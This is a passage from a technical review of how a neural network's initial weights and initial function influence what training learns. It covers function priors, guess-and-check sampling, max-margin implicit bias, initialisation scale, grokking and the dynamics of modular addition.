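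Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce a photograph and were surprised to find that the size of the initial weights affected the picture the networks learned, even though it had made no difference to the complexity of networks with random weights. They attribute this to difficulties in optimisation, but it may also be that more of the initial function survived training.

### Does a simple prior carry over to trained networks?

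For the photograph, the networks learned to predict a pixel's brightness from its coordinates, training on 40% of the pixels of a 64-by-64 image. Designs that produced more high frequencies with random weights also filled in the missing pixels with more high-frequency detail.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its parameters set the strength and position of each wave. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent fitted the training pixels perfectly, but the predictions for the other pixels were essentially random. So gradient descent doesn't favour smooth functions in every network, and whether it does depends at least partly on the architecture.

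The experiment shows that the architecture matters, but not which of its effects is responsible. The effect of the prior is hard to isolate because, in a network that is a weighted sum of fixed waves, the same waves determine both the random initial functions and the tangent kernel. A flat prior therefore comes with a flat kernel, which learns all frequencies equally fast and does not favour smooth interpolation.

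Teney and colleagues use a similar argument against Ramasinghe and colleagues. They accept that networks that start with high frequencies learn high-frequency solutions, but attribute both to the architecture and weight size, which favour a certain level of complexity before and after training. The Gaussian network that Ramasinghe's group pre-trained on a constant fits this account well, because its output was flat after pre-training but still became jagged.

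Teney and colleagues tested whether a network's initial function affects its final one by pre-training ReLU and tanh networks on high-frequency sine waves, then training them on lower-frequency waves running in another direction. High frequencies persisted early in the second stage, much more so in the tanh networks, but disappeared with enough further training. Teney and colleagues conclude that the initial function doesn't cause the final one, and that Ramasinghe's group probably stopped training too soon.

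They call these results preliminary and give no figures. Stopping training too soon also can't explain every case, because when the samples miss the ripple, there is no error for longer training to correct. The two groups' results wouldn't conflict if the samples of the slower waves were dense enough to expose the fast ones.

Teney and colleagues traced the difference between ReLU and tanh networks to how their weights encode high frequencies. Before the second round of training, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys the pattern of connections. The ReLU networks completely lost their tendency towards high frequencies, while the tanh networks kept some of it. High frequencies in a ReLU network therefore depend on a precise arrangement of weights, which later training can easily disturb, whereas in a tanh network they depend partly on the weights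 being large.

### Weakening the prior with larger weights

If a simple prior causes good generalisation, making the prior less simple should raise test error. ReLU networks are no use for this test because their prior hardly changes with weight size. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh networks instead.

When the initial weights of a deep tanh network are small, each layer tends to bring similar inputs closer together. Large enough weights put the network in the chaotic regime, where each layer pushes similar inputs apart and, after many layers, two almost identical inputs can give unrelated outputs. Mingard and colleagues moved ten-layer networks into this regime by raising the standard deviation of the initial weights, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8 (in units adjusted for layer width).

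They again used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, and tested it on the other 64. With $\sigma_w=1$, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and the most common solution found by training was typically simpler than the target. With $\sigma_w=8$, the most common solution was typically more complex than the target, and test error on simple targets was much higher. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

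The chaotic networks still had a strong bias towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But this wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20, so even a slightly weaker bias makes nearly all random networks complex.

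Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict how complex the functions found by SGD would be. They estimated the chance that a function of each complexity would fit the training data, and multiplied it by the prior. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of getting 64 random training examples right, so the data rule out most functions that are far from the target. The predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both values of $\sigma_w$, several targets and several training set sizes.

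The pattern was the same on real images, though the evidence is less direct. For tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with the number of layers, and random networks with larger weights computed more complex functions. Corrupting up to half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the simpler prior.

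These experiments are good evidence that the complexity of random networks predicts the complexity of trained ones. They can't distinguish the prior from other explanations, because larger tanh weights also make the tangent kernel less smooth and start each run from a high-frequency function. Mingard and colleagues stopped training as soon as the network made no errors on the training set, which makes it especially easy to mistake a remaining trace of the initial function for an effect of the prior. The match with the Bayesian calculation favours the prior, but in wide networks posterior samples also contain traces of their initial functions.

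### Is SGD just a way of sampling from the prior?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) had already tested the assumption that SGD samples almost uniformly from the networks that fit the training data. They compared how often SGD arrives at each function with how often random sampling would.

In their main experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each trained network's function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different functions. They drew a million samples from SGD, each starting from new random weights, and a million from the posterior.

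The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior, so gradient descent had no advantage over sampling from the prior in this experiment. The two methods' probabilities also correlated strongly for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothes, and for a network that classified film reviews.

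This is weaker evidence for the prior than it first appears, for two reasons. First, Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of individual images gave a good estimate of the chance of getting several wrong together. Two methods that agree on how hard each of the 100 images is will therefore agree on the probability of nearly every one of the $10^{30}$ functions. Two accurate digit classifiers might well agree on the difficulty of each image even if they had reached their solutions in different ways.

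Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues calculated the posterior for an infinitely wide network instead. At that width, gradient descent and posterior sampling follow almost the same formula, so kernel theory would predict a fairly close match. The comparison is informative about wide networks on easy tasks, but it doesn't show how much gradient descent adds in narrower networks, or when there are too few training examples to determine most of the test labels.

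### Guess-and-check

A more direct test, called guess-and-check, draws a finite network's weights at random and redraws them until the network classifies every training example correctly. It involves no training, so training effects such as spectral bias can't influence the result. The procedure is extremely slow, so the experiments use tiny training sets. A random labelling of 16 images in two classes is right once in 65,536 attempts, and a labelling of 32 images once in about four billion.

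Chiang and co-authors (ICLR 2023) reported that guess-and-check networks generalise about as well as networks trained by SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis: among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the space than those that generalise badly. If so, any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises well. Teney and colleagues report reproducing the result with squared error instead of cross-entropy, but not with their network that has no preference among frequencies. They take this to mean that the volumes depend on the architecture and not on the choice of loss.

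Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the SGD half of the comparison. Chiang and co-authors had drawn each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the weights much larger than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so the cross-entropy loss is already close to zero by the time the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops improving the network.

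Using 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small convolutional networks each with SGD and guess-and-check. With large initial weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard-sized initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess-and-check stayed about the same, because the scale of the weights in their ReLU networks doesn't affect which class gets the higher score.

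Changing the scale of the weights cut SGD's error rate from 16.4% to 3.7% without changing the prior over classifications, so the prior can't explain the improvement. This is a serious problem for the view that SGD merely samples from the prior. But guess-and-check, which relies on random sampling alone, did far better than the 50% expected by chance, and covered about 70% of the distance from chance to properly trained networks.

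Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified all 16 training images correctly, but the cross-entropy loss still had a gradient, and further training improved nearly all of them. They reached about the same test accuracy as networks trained from ordinary random weights. For these networks at least, starting from a mediocre solution had no visible effect on final test accuracy, unlike starting from a network that has memorised random labels.

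They then varied the size of the networks. Making them wider improved SGD but generally had no effect on guess-and-check, which fits the finding that width doesn't change the complexity of random networks. The benefit of width must therefore come from gradient descent. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. They claim only that depth is harmful with training sets this small.

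### Where width hurts and depth helps

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved theorems about guess-and-check in a simpler problem. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many matrices fit. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of the same few rows. The learner writes its guess as a product of $d$ weight matrices, $W=W_d\cdots W_2W_1$, like a network with $d$ layers, and may apply a function such as tanh between them.

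The first theorem is about width, the size of the inner matrices. If the function between the layers is antisymmetric, as tanh, sine and the identity are, guess-and-check gets worse as the width grows, until it is no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. This happens because each entry of $W$ is a sum over all the units in a layer. As the number of units grows, the entries become independent Gaussian variables, so measuring some combinations of them gives no information about the unmeasured ones.

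Gradient descent can do much better on the same problem. An earlier theorem, which Alexander and colleagues restate, shows that gradient descent approximately recovers the matrix when the network has two layers with no activation function between them, the measurements are suitable and the initial weights are very small. They believe the two theorems together give the first proven case in which a network needs gradient descent to generalise. Because the initial weights are so small, the initial matrix is almost zero, so the success doesn't depend on an informative starting point.

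The theorem on depth gives the opposite result. It assumes no function between the layers, a true matrix of rank one, and weights rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size. Under these conditions, the probability that guess-and-check fails falls at least as fast as $1/d$, where $d$ is the depth. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If each layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, ten layers would stretch it 58 times as much. The product of a deep stack is therefore nearly a rank-one matrix before any data is used, and most of the deep stacks that fit the measurements have products close to the true matrix.

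So depth helps here because it produces a prior that matches the target. The theorem wouldn't apply to a target of higher rank, where a strong preference for rank one could hurt. A prior's value always depends on this match, and Mingard and colleagues' simple prior likewise stopped helping when the targets were complex.

The result on width also depends on the problem. In the proof, each column of the matrix is the network's output for a different input, and these inputs have nothing in common. For antisymmetric units, a wide random network's outputs at such inputs are independent, so fitting some of them doesn't help predict the rest. Two photographs of the same digit have a lot in common, and a wide random network tends to give them similar outputs. This is probably why width reduced guess-and-check to chance in the matrix problem but had no effect on it in Peleg and Hein's image experiments.

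### How the balance changes with more data

Guess-and-check can't go far beyond 30 training images, and gradient descent might matter less with more images. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites work from the same year by Yang and co-authors, who used methods from molecular physics to estimate volumes with much more data. In many of the models they studied, the typical network that fitted the data generalised at least as well as one trained by SGD.

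Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, which let them ask how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They estimated these numbers with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which changes a few weights at a time and favours the combinations it has visited least. It can therefore reach settings that fit the training data perfectly, which random guessing would almost never find. The most common test accuracy among those settings is the one to expect from guess-and-check, which tries random weights until they fit the training data perfectly.

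They tested three architectures on the ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The table gives test accuracy on MNIST for the basic architecture, which has about 76,000 weights. The last column gives the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
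| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for every architecture and data set, with either full-batch gradient descent or SGD, although 4 of the 12 gaps grew between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the prior becomes the main influence as the training set grows.

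The last column of the table gives some reason for caution about that conclusion. The accuracy gap between any two methods must become small as both approach 100%. On MNIST, the ratio of random sampling's errors to gradient descent's rose as the training set grew, for all three architectures. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the basic architecture, so the data don't settle the matter. These are also small networks with an unusual restriction on their weights, and 600 images is still a very small training set.

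In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from what makes one network better than another. Random sampling reached 75% accuracy on a ten-class problem, where chance is 10%, without any gradient steps, so the prior explains much of why networks generalise at all. But it does not explain why gradient descent made fewer than half as many errors on the same problem.

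## Does the initial function still matter when training maximises the margin or learns features?

Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling must come from something other than the function prior. One possible source is a large margin between the training points and the decision boundary. If gradient descent found the largest possible margin from any starting point, the initial function might not matter.

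### How a linear classifier outgrows its start

The clearest result is for a linear classifier, which outputs w·x for an input x and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign. Its margin is the smallest value of $y_n\,w\cdot x_n/\|w\|$ over the training examples, where $y_n$ is the correct label. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is $\log(1+e^{-u})$ on one example, where $u=y\,w\cdot x$. Suppose the data are separable, so that some w classifies every example correctly and no finite weights minimise the training loss.

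Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t small enough steps of gradient descent, the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ such that every } y_n\,w\cdot x_n\ge 1 .$$

The vector $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set. The starting weights affect only $\rho(t)$. Since the first term grows without limit, the direction of $w(t)$ tends to the maximum-margin direction for any starting weights.

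This happens because the loss gives each example a weight of roughly $e^{-u}$ in the gradient. An example with u = 20 counts only 0.00005 times as much as one with u = 10. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore supply almost the whole gradient, and those examples determine the maximum margin. The result depends on this exponential decay. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it fails for losses that decay much more slowly.

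As in linear regression, though, training never removes the part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. That part only becomes small compared with the rest of the weights.

Suppose a linear classifier has one training example, (1, 0), with label +1. The loss is $e^{-u}$, where u is the label times the classifier's output, and this is almost the same as the logistic loss for large u. From initial weights (0, 5), gradient flow reaches (log(1 + t), 5) at time t. The maximum-margin classifier has direction (1, 0), so it labels the test point (1, −2) as +1. The trained classifier outputs log(1 + t) − 10 at that point, which is negative until t reaches about 22,000. If the second weight had started at 10, the classifier would get this point wrong until t reached about 485 million.

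In the kernel regime, a ripple in a network's initial function should fade in the same way when the network is trained with cross-entropy, because the ripple keeps its size while the rest of the function grows. With squared loss, the outputs stop growing once they match the targets, so the ripple's share of the function stays constant.

### Halving the deviation means squaring the training time

The gap between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the gap requires squaring t. The gap at 1,000 steps halves by about a million steps and halves again by about a trillion. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so training can look finished while the classifier's direction is still changing.

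Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the held-out loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts this rise, because larger outputs increase the loss on images the network still misclassifies. The slow improvement in error fits a slowly growing margin, but a change of 0.2 percentage points in one run is weak evidence.

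If the theory's rate applied to this network, halving the remaining deviation would require reducing the loss to its square, about $10^{-9}$. If the loss fell as $1/t$, that would take about 130 million passes. For linear models, Nacson and colleagues proved that increasing the step size as the gradient vanishes improves the convergence rate to $\log t/\sqrt t$.

### Networks can have several margin solutions

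In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), Lyu and Li extended the linear result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by $c^D$. A ReLU network with D layers and no biases has this property. If training drives the loss to zero, any direction that the weights settle into satisfies the first-order conditions of the problem

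$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{such that every } y_n f(\theta,x_n)\ge 1 .$$

These first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions, require θ to be a linear combination of the gradients of $y_n f(\theta,x_n)$ with non-negative coefficients. Only examples exactly at the margin can have positive coefficients. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves a similar theorem for some other optimisers, with a different norm. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li also observed the margin growing steadily in networks that had already fitted MNIST and CIFAR images.

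The KKT conditions make some features of the initialisation irrelevant. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) shows that, in networks of leaky ReLU units (which shrink negative inputs instead of zeroing them), these conditions force each unit's output weight to have the same magnitude as its vector of input weights. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the squares of these two magnitudes constant, so a network that starts unbalanced never becomes exactly balanced, but the imbalance becomes negligible relative to the weights as both magnitudes grow.

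But the largest margin isn't the only solution that satisfies the KKT conditions. A linear classifier has just one, while a network can have several, and then the start can permanently decide between them. Consider

$$f(x)=u_1^3x_1+u_2^3x_2,$$

with positive weights and a single training example, (1, 2), labelled +1. Under gradient flow, $u_1$ grows in proportion to $3u_1^2$ and $u_2$ in proportion to $6u_2^2$. The larger a weight gets, the faster it grows, so one weight runs away from the other.

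Solving these equations shows that $u_1$ grows without limit while $u_2$ stays bounded if $u_1$ starts more than twice as large as $u_2$. From (0.3, 0.1), $u_2$ never exceeds 0.3, so the final classifier depends only on $x_1$. From (0.1, 0.1), the final classifier depends only on $x_2$. Both classifiers satisfy the KKT conditions, but the second has twice the margin for the same parameter norm. They also give the test point (1, −1) different labels, and further training won't change that.

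Dividing both initial weights by a thousand makes the initial function a billion times smaller but doesn't change which weight comes to dominate. The initial weights can therefore determine the solution even when almost none of the initial function remains in it. This is a different kind of influence from a ripple in the initial function that remains after training.

Simulations on tiny data sets in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) showed both kinds of selection. In one case, networks with small initial weights ended at a local optimum instead of following the path that networks with larger initial weights took. In another, several solutions had equally large margins, and the initial weights determined which one training approached.

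Another limitation is that Lyu and Li's theorem describes the weights. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) points out that this reveals little about the function a given architecture learns. More is known about linear networks, which have no activation functions and so always compute a weighted sum of their inputs. Fully connected linear networks minimise the L2 norm of the coefficients in that sum. Linear convolutional networks with full-length filters instead favour coefficients with few frequencies, even though they can represent the same functions.

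Those are frequencies across the pixels of an image, not frequencies of the network's function. Still, this preference about frequency comes from the architecture and not from the initial spectrum. For nonlinear networks, Moroshko and colleagues cite Chizat and Bach (2020) for a stronger result: in infinitely wide ReLU networks with one input, the limit solves a margin problem stated in terms of functions.

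### Initialisation scale and the choice of norm

The size of the initial weights can also change what training minimises. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) derived this effect exactly in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, for a diagonal linear network trained on squared error. The network computes β·x, where each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, $\beta_i=w_{+,i}^2-w_{-,i}^2$. All the weights start at the same value α, so the initial function is zero whatever α is. The model therefore separates the effect of initialisation scale from that of the initial function.

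Among the coefficients that fit the data, gradient flow finds the ones that minimise

$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2 .$$

For small z, q(z) is close to $z^2/4$, so a large α gives the solution with the minimum L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows roughly like |z| log |z|, so as α shrinks the solution approaches the one with the minimum L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Minimising the L2 norm tends to spread the solution over many coefficients, while minimising the L1 norm tends to concentrate it in a few.

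For example, suppose the only training input is (1, 2) and its target is 2. Woodworth and colleagues' equations give these solutions:

| Initial weight α | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| very large (minimum L2 norm) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| approaching zero (minimum L1 norm) | 0 | 1 |

The weights grow exponentially, at rates that depend on the inputs. A weight that starts small has to double many times, and each doubling increases the ratio of the coefficient with the stronger input to the other. When the inputs are nearly equal, reaching a given ratio takes far more doublings. If the training input were (1, 1.1), α would have to be about $10^{-11}$ for the first coefficient to end up at 1% of the second.

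Woodworth and colleagues also allowed the initial weights to differ from one another. At large scales, the solution minimises a weighted L2 norm that penalises coefficients less if their initial weights are larger. At very small scales, it minimises the L1 norm, whatever the relative sizes of the initial weights. They saw the same pattern in ReLU networks with one input and 10,000 hidden units. With small initial weights, the trained function joined the data points with straight lines, whichever layer had the larger weights. With large initial weights, it was a smooth curve whose shape depended on the balance between the layers.

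The scale of the initial weights affected test error on real data too. Woodworth and colleagues trained a network with 5,000 hidden ReLU units on MNIST using cross-entropy. Its test error was about 1.4% when they multiplied the standard initial weights by 2 or less, and about 2.4% when they multiplied them by 50 or more, although every network fitted the training set perfectly. They attribute the higher error to the kernel regime, and it is close to the 2.7% they got by training only the output layer. But they don't mention cancelling the initial function in this test, and multiplying both layers' weights by 50 makes that function 2,500 times as large. Some of the extra error may come from what remains of it after training.

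### Does real training get that far?

In regression, the scale of the initial weights determines which norm training minimises. In classification, the outcome also depends on how long training runs, because the loss never reaches zero and the weights never stop growing. With unlimited time, the diagonal network leaves the kernel regime from any finite start, but if its initial weights are large enough, it is still in that regime when it reaches a given training loss.

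In a diagonal network with D layers, Moroshko and colleagues found that the change depends on how $\log(1/\epsilon)$ compares with $\alpha^D$, where ε is the training loss. While $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is much smaller, the network finds the maximum margin in the L2 norm. When the two are comparable, and provided the same examples stay closest to the boundary, it minimises the same in-between penalty as in regression. The network approaches its final solution only when $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is much larger.

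Reaching that final stage requires extremely small losses. For a two-layer network trained on three points, an initial weight of 1 required a loss of about $10^{-434}$, which is too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic to represent. With an initial weight of 100, just leaving the kernel regime required a loss of about $10^{-8700}$. More layers and smaller initial weights both make the required losses less extreme, but networks that start with very small weights are slow to begin learning.

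For comparison, Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached a loss of 0.00003 after 4,000 passes, which makes $\log(1/\epsilon)$ about 10. If ordinary networks behave like diagonal ones, ordinary training stops in the intermediate range, where the scale and shape of the initial weights still affect the solution. This extrapolates a long way from three data points, but a theorem about infinite training can't show that the initialisation is irrelevant in practice.

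### Grokking as a change of norm

In grokking, a network reaches almost zero training error, does badly on test data for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalise. So late training can matter a great deal even when the training error barely changes.

Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, explain this by the norm that training favours. They studied linear regression with an explicit penalty on a norm and sparse targets, in which only a few coefficients are non-zero. They asked how much the test error falls for each reduction in training error just before the fit becomes exact. In very overparameterised problems with sparse enough targets, this late improvement was larger for norms closer to L1. With the L2 norm, the last step to an exact fit did not reduce the test error when there was no noise, and increased it when there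 was.

They also constructed an extreme case, a mixture of the L1 norm and a norm that favours equal-sized coefficients. A small change in the mixture takes the solution from recovering the target exactly to doing no better than predicting zero everywhere, though both solutions fit the training data exactly.

In this account, initialisation affects generalisation through its scale. Kur and colleagues tested this in diagonal linear networks and found that generalisation improved more late in training when the initial weights were smaller and the targets sparser. In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, these late gains shrank as they increased the scale of the output, which is consistent with the theory. The theory compares solutions with different penalties rather than following training over time, so it predicts how much a network can gain late in training but not how long the gain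 takes.

Kur and colleagues contrast their account with an analysis by Xu and co-authors (2026) of grokking in regression with an L2 penalty. In that analysis, the delay occurs because weight decay is slow to remove a part of the initial weights that is irrelevant to the training data. This part is essentially the surviving ripple from earlier sections, and the test error stays high until it is gone. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could both lose this part and move towards a sparser solution.

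### Frequencies that compete within each neuron

Modular arithmetic also shows the role of initial frequencies most clearly in a network that learns features. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden ReLU neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 22 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 23. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. Each list of 23 weights can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves at 11 frequencies.

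Each neuron's weights start out random and contain all 11 frequencies. After training, each neuron has just one frequency, but all 11 are still present across the 512 neurons.

He and colleagues derived the early dynamics for a simpler unit that squares its input, starting from small weights. For a given frequency in a given neuron, let a be its strength in the input weights and b its strength in the output weights. Let δ be its misalignment, which is the difference between the output wave's phase and twice the input wave's phase. Then approximately

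$$\frac{da}{dt}=2p\,ab\cos\delta,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=p\,a^2\cos\delta,$$

where p = 23. The misalignment shrinks over time, and a frequency grows fastest once it is aligned.

As in the two-weight example, stronger frequencies grow disproportionately faster. Suppose two frequencies are aligned and balanced between the layers, and one starts 10% stronger. By the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, it is 11 times as strong as the other. He and colleagues call this a lottery, since each frequency's random initial strength and alignment decide whether it wins. Their proof covers the case where all frequencies start equally strong, so that alignment alone decides. In simulations, a larger initial strength also helps a frequency win.

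This is the most direct evidence that initial frequencies influence what a feature-learning network finally learns. It doesn't depend on spectral bias, because the equations are the same for every frequency and low ones have no advantage. The frequencies here are those of individual neurons' weights, and you can't predict which one will dominate each neuron from the spectrum of the whole network's initial function.

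### Does it matter which frequency wins?

Which frequency wins in any one neuron probably matters very little for test error. He et al. built networks by hand with 128 neurons of fixed strength and varied the number of frequencies. The average loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.029 with four and $7\times10^{-15}$ with all 11. With a single frequency, the loss barely depended on which one they chose, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 across the possible choices.

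Even the number of frequencies may affect the loss more than the error rate. The formula He and colleagues give for a neuron's output implies that one frequency is enough to get every answer right, if the neurons' phases are evenly spread so that their unwanted terms cancel. But for the hardest pairs of numbers, the margin between the correct answer's output and the next highest is tiny. Adding frequencies widens it.

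This suggests that the two accounts explain different parts of the outcome. He and colleagues show that with small initial weights, reducing the loss early in training is nearly equivalent to increasing the average margin. This effect is the same from every random start, and it produces neurons with a single frequency. The start then determines which frequency each neuron learns. If a neuron is equally likely to learn any of the frequencies, the chance that 512 neurons miss a particular one is about $6\times10^{-22}$, so it doesn't matter much which neuron learns which. With only 20 neurons, one or two frequencies would typically be missing, and the random start could affect the margin.

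Most of these experiments trained on all 529 possible pairs, leaving none for testing. In a separate run, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, and the network grokked. By the time it had memorised the training pairs, each neuron already had a dominant frequency, but weaker frequencies remained as noise. The network failed on every held-out pair except those whose reverse was in the training set, such as 3 + 5 when it had trained on 5 + 3. Test loss then fell sharply as weight decay removed the weaker frequencies. In this run, the remaining weaker frequencies seem to do more harm than a different dominant frequency would, although nobody tested this by forcing neurons in a trained network to take particular frequencies.

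### Where the margin and initial-spectrum accounts conflict

The margin results don't apply to regression with squared loss, where the weights converge to a finite solution, so they don't conflict there with the strong claim that the initial spectrum determines the solution. With cross-entropy in the kernel regime, that claim can't be right about the end of training, because the initial function's share of the output tends to zero whatever the initialisation.

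How soon that happens depends on how large the initial function is. If a network's outputs start at around 1, they have to grow to about 11.5 to reach a cross-entropy loss of $10^{-5}$ on two classes, and by then the initial function is a minor part of the result. But a network that has memorised random labels to the same loss starts its second round of training with outputs of about 11.5, which are already as large as it needs. The damage that Ramasinghe and colleagues found from random-label starts is therefore compatible with the margin theorems, because those networks may never have reached the stage the theorems describe.

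In deep networks, the damage could also be permanent, if the random-label start leads to a different solution of the margin problem. Training for much longer could help distinguish these explanations, because the gap in test accuracy should keep narrowing if the starting function is only fading slowly, but should remain if the network has reached a worse solution. At ordinary step sizes the narrowing might be too slow to see, but Moroshko and colleagues sped up their simulations by dividing the gradient by the loss, and doing the same here might make the test practical.

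## Do standard training recipes erase the influence of the initial network?

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of a bad start fades with continued training. They trained networks whose initial weights differed in size, and varied the optimiser, the learning rate (the step size) and the batch size (the number of examples per step). They call any remaining dependence on the starting weights "initialisation memory". They measure it by averaging test accuracy over several random seeds at each initialisation scale, then taking the difference between the highest and lowest averages. This difference is zero if a recipe completely erases the effect of the initial scale.

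Their main network was ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained with cross-entropy on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They multiplied a conventional random initialisation by a factor $\sigma_w$, using 25 values from 0.1 to 2.5. Combining these with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds gave 6,250 trained networks. They kept the basic recipe plain, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and shrank over 300 passes through the data, and no augmentation.

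With SGD and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 67.5% at $\sigma_w=1$ and 58.6% at the largest. Average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale, so this is a difference between solutions that fit the data almost equally well. Training for 5,000 passes barely changed the spread, though that test used only one seed per scale. Other changes to the recipe mattered far more:

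| Recipe, with batches of 128 | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 passes | about 26 |
| The same with augmentation | 18.9 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Standard recipe | 0.0 |

The standard recipe combines SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, augmentation and weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. It reached 94.2% accuracy, the best in the study, at both $\sigma_w=0.1$ and $\sigma_w=2.5$, the only two scales Das and colleagues tried with it.

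The augmented SGD runs are harder to interpret because the networks with the largest initial weights fitted only 76% of their training images, so part of the 18.9-point spread comes from unfinished training. Much deeper networks had the same problem even without augmentation, with ResNet-56 reaching only 61% training accuracy from the largest initial weights.

### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues explain these results with a model that has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and computes $f(x)=abx$. Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $ab$. Under gradient flow,

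$$\frac{da}{dt}=-gb,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-ga .$$

Both $a^2$ and $b^2$ therefore change at the rate $-2gab$, so gradient flow conserves their difference $D=a^2-b^2$ exactly. Suppose the data require $ab=1$ and training starts from $a=1$, $b=6$. Then $D$ stays at −35 however long training runs, and the final weights have $a^2+b^2\approx35.1$, although the smallest solution has $a^2+b^2=2$.

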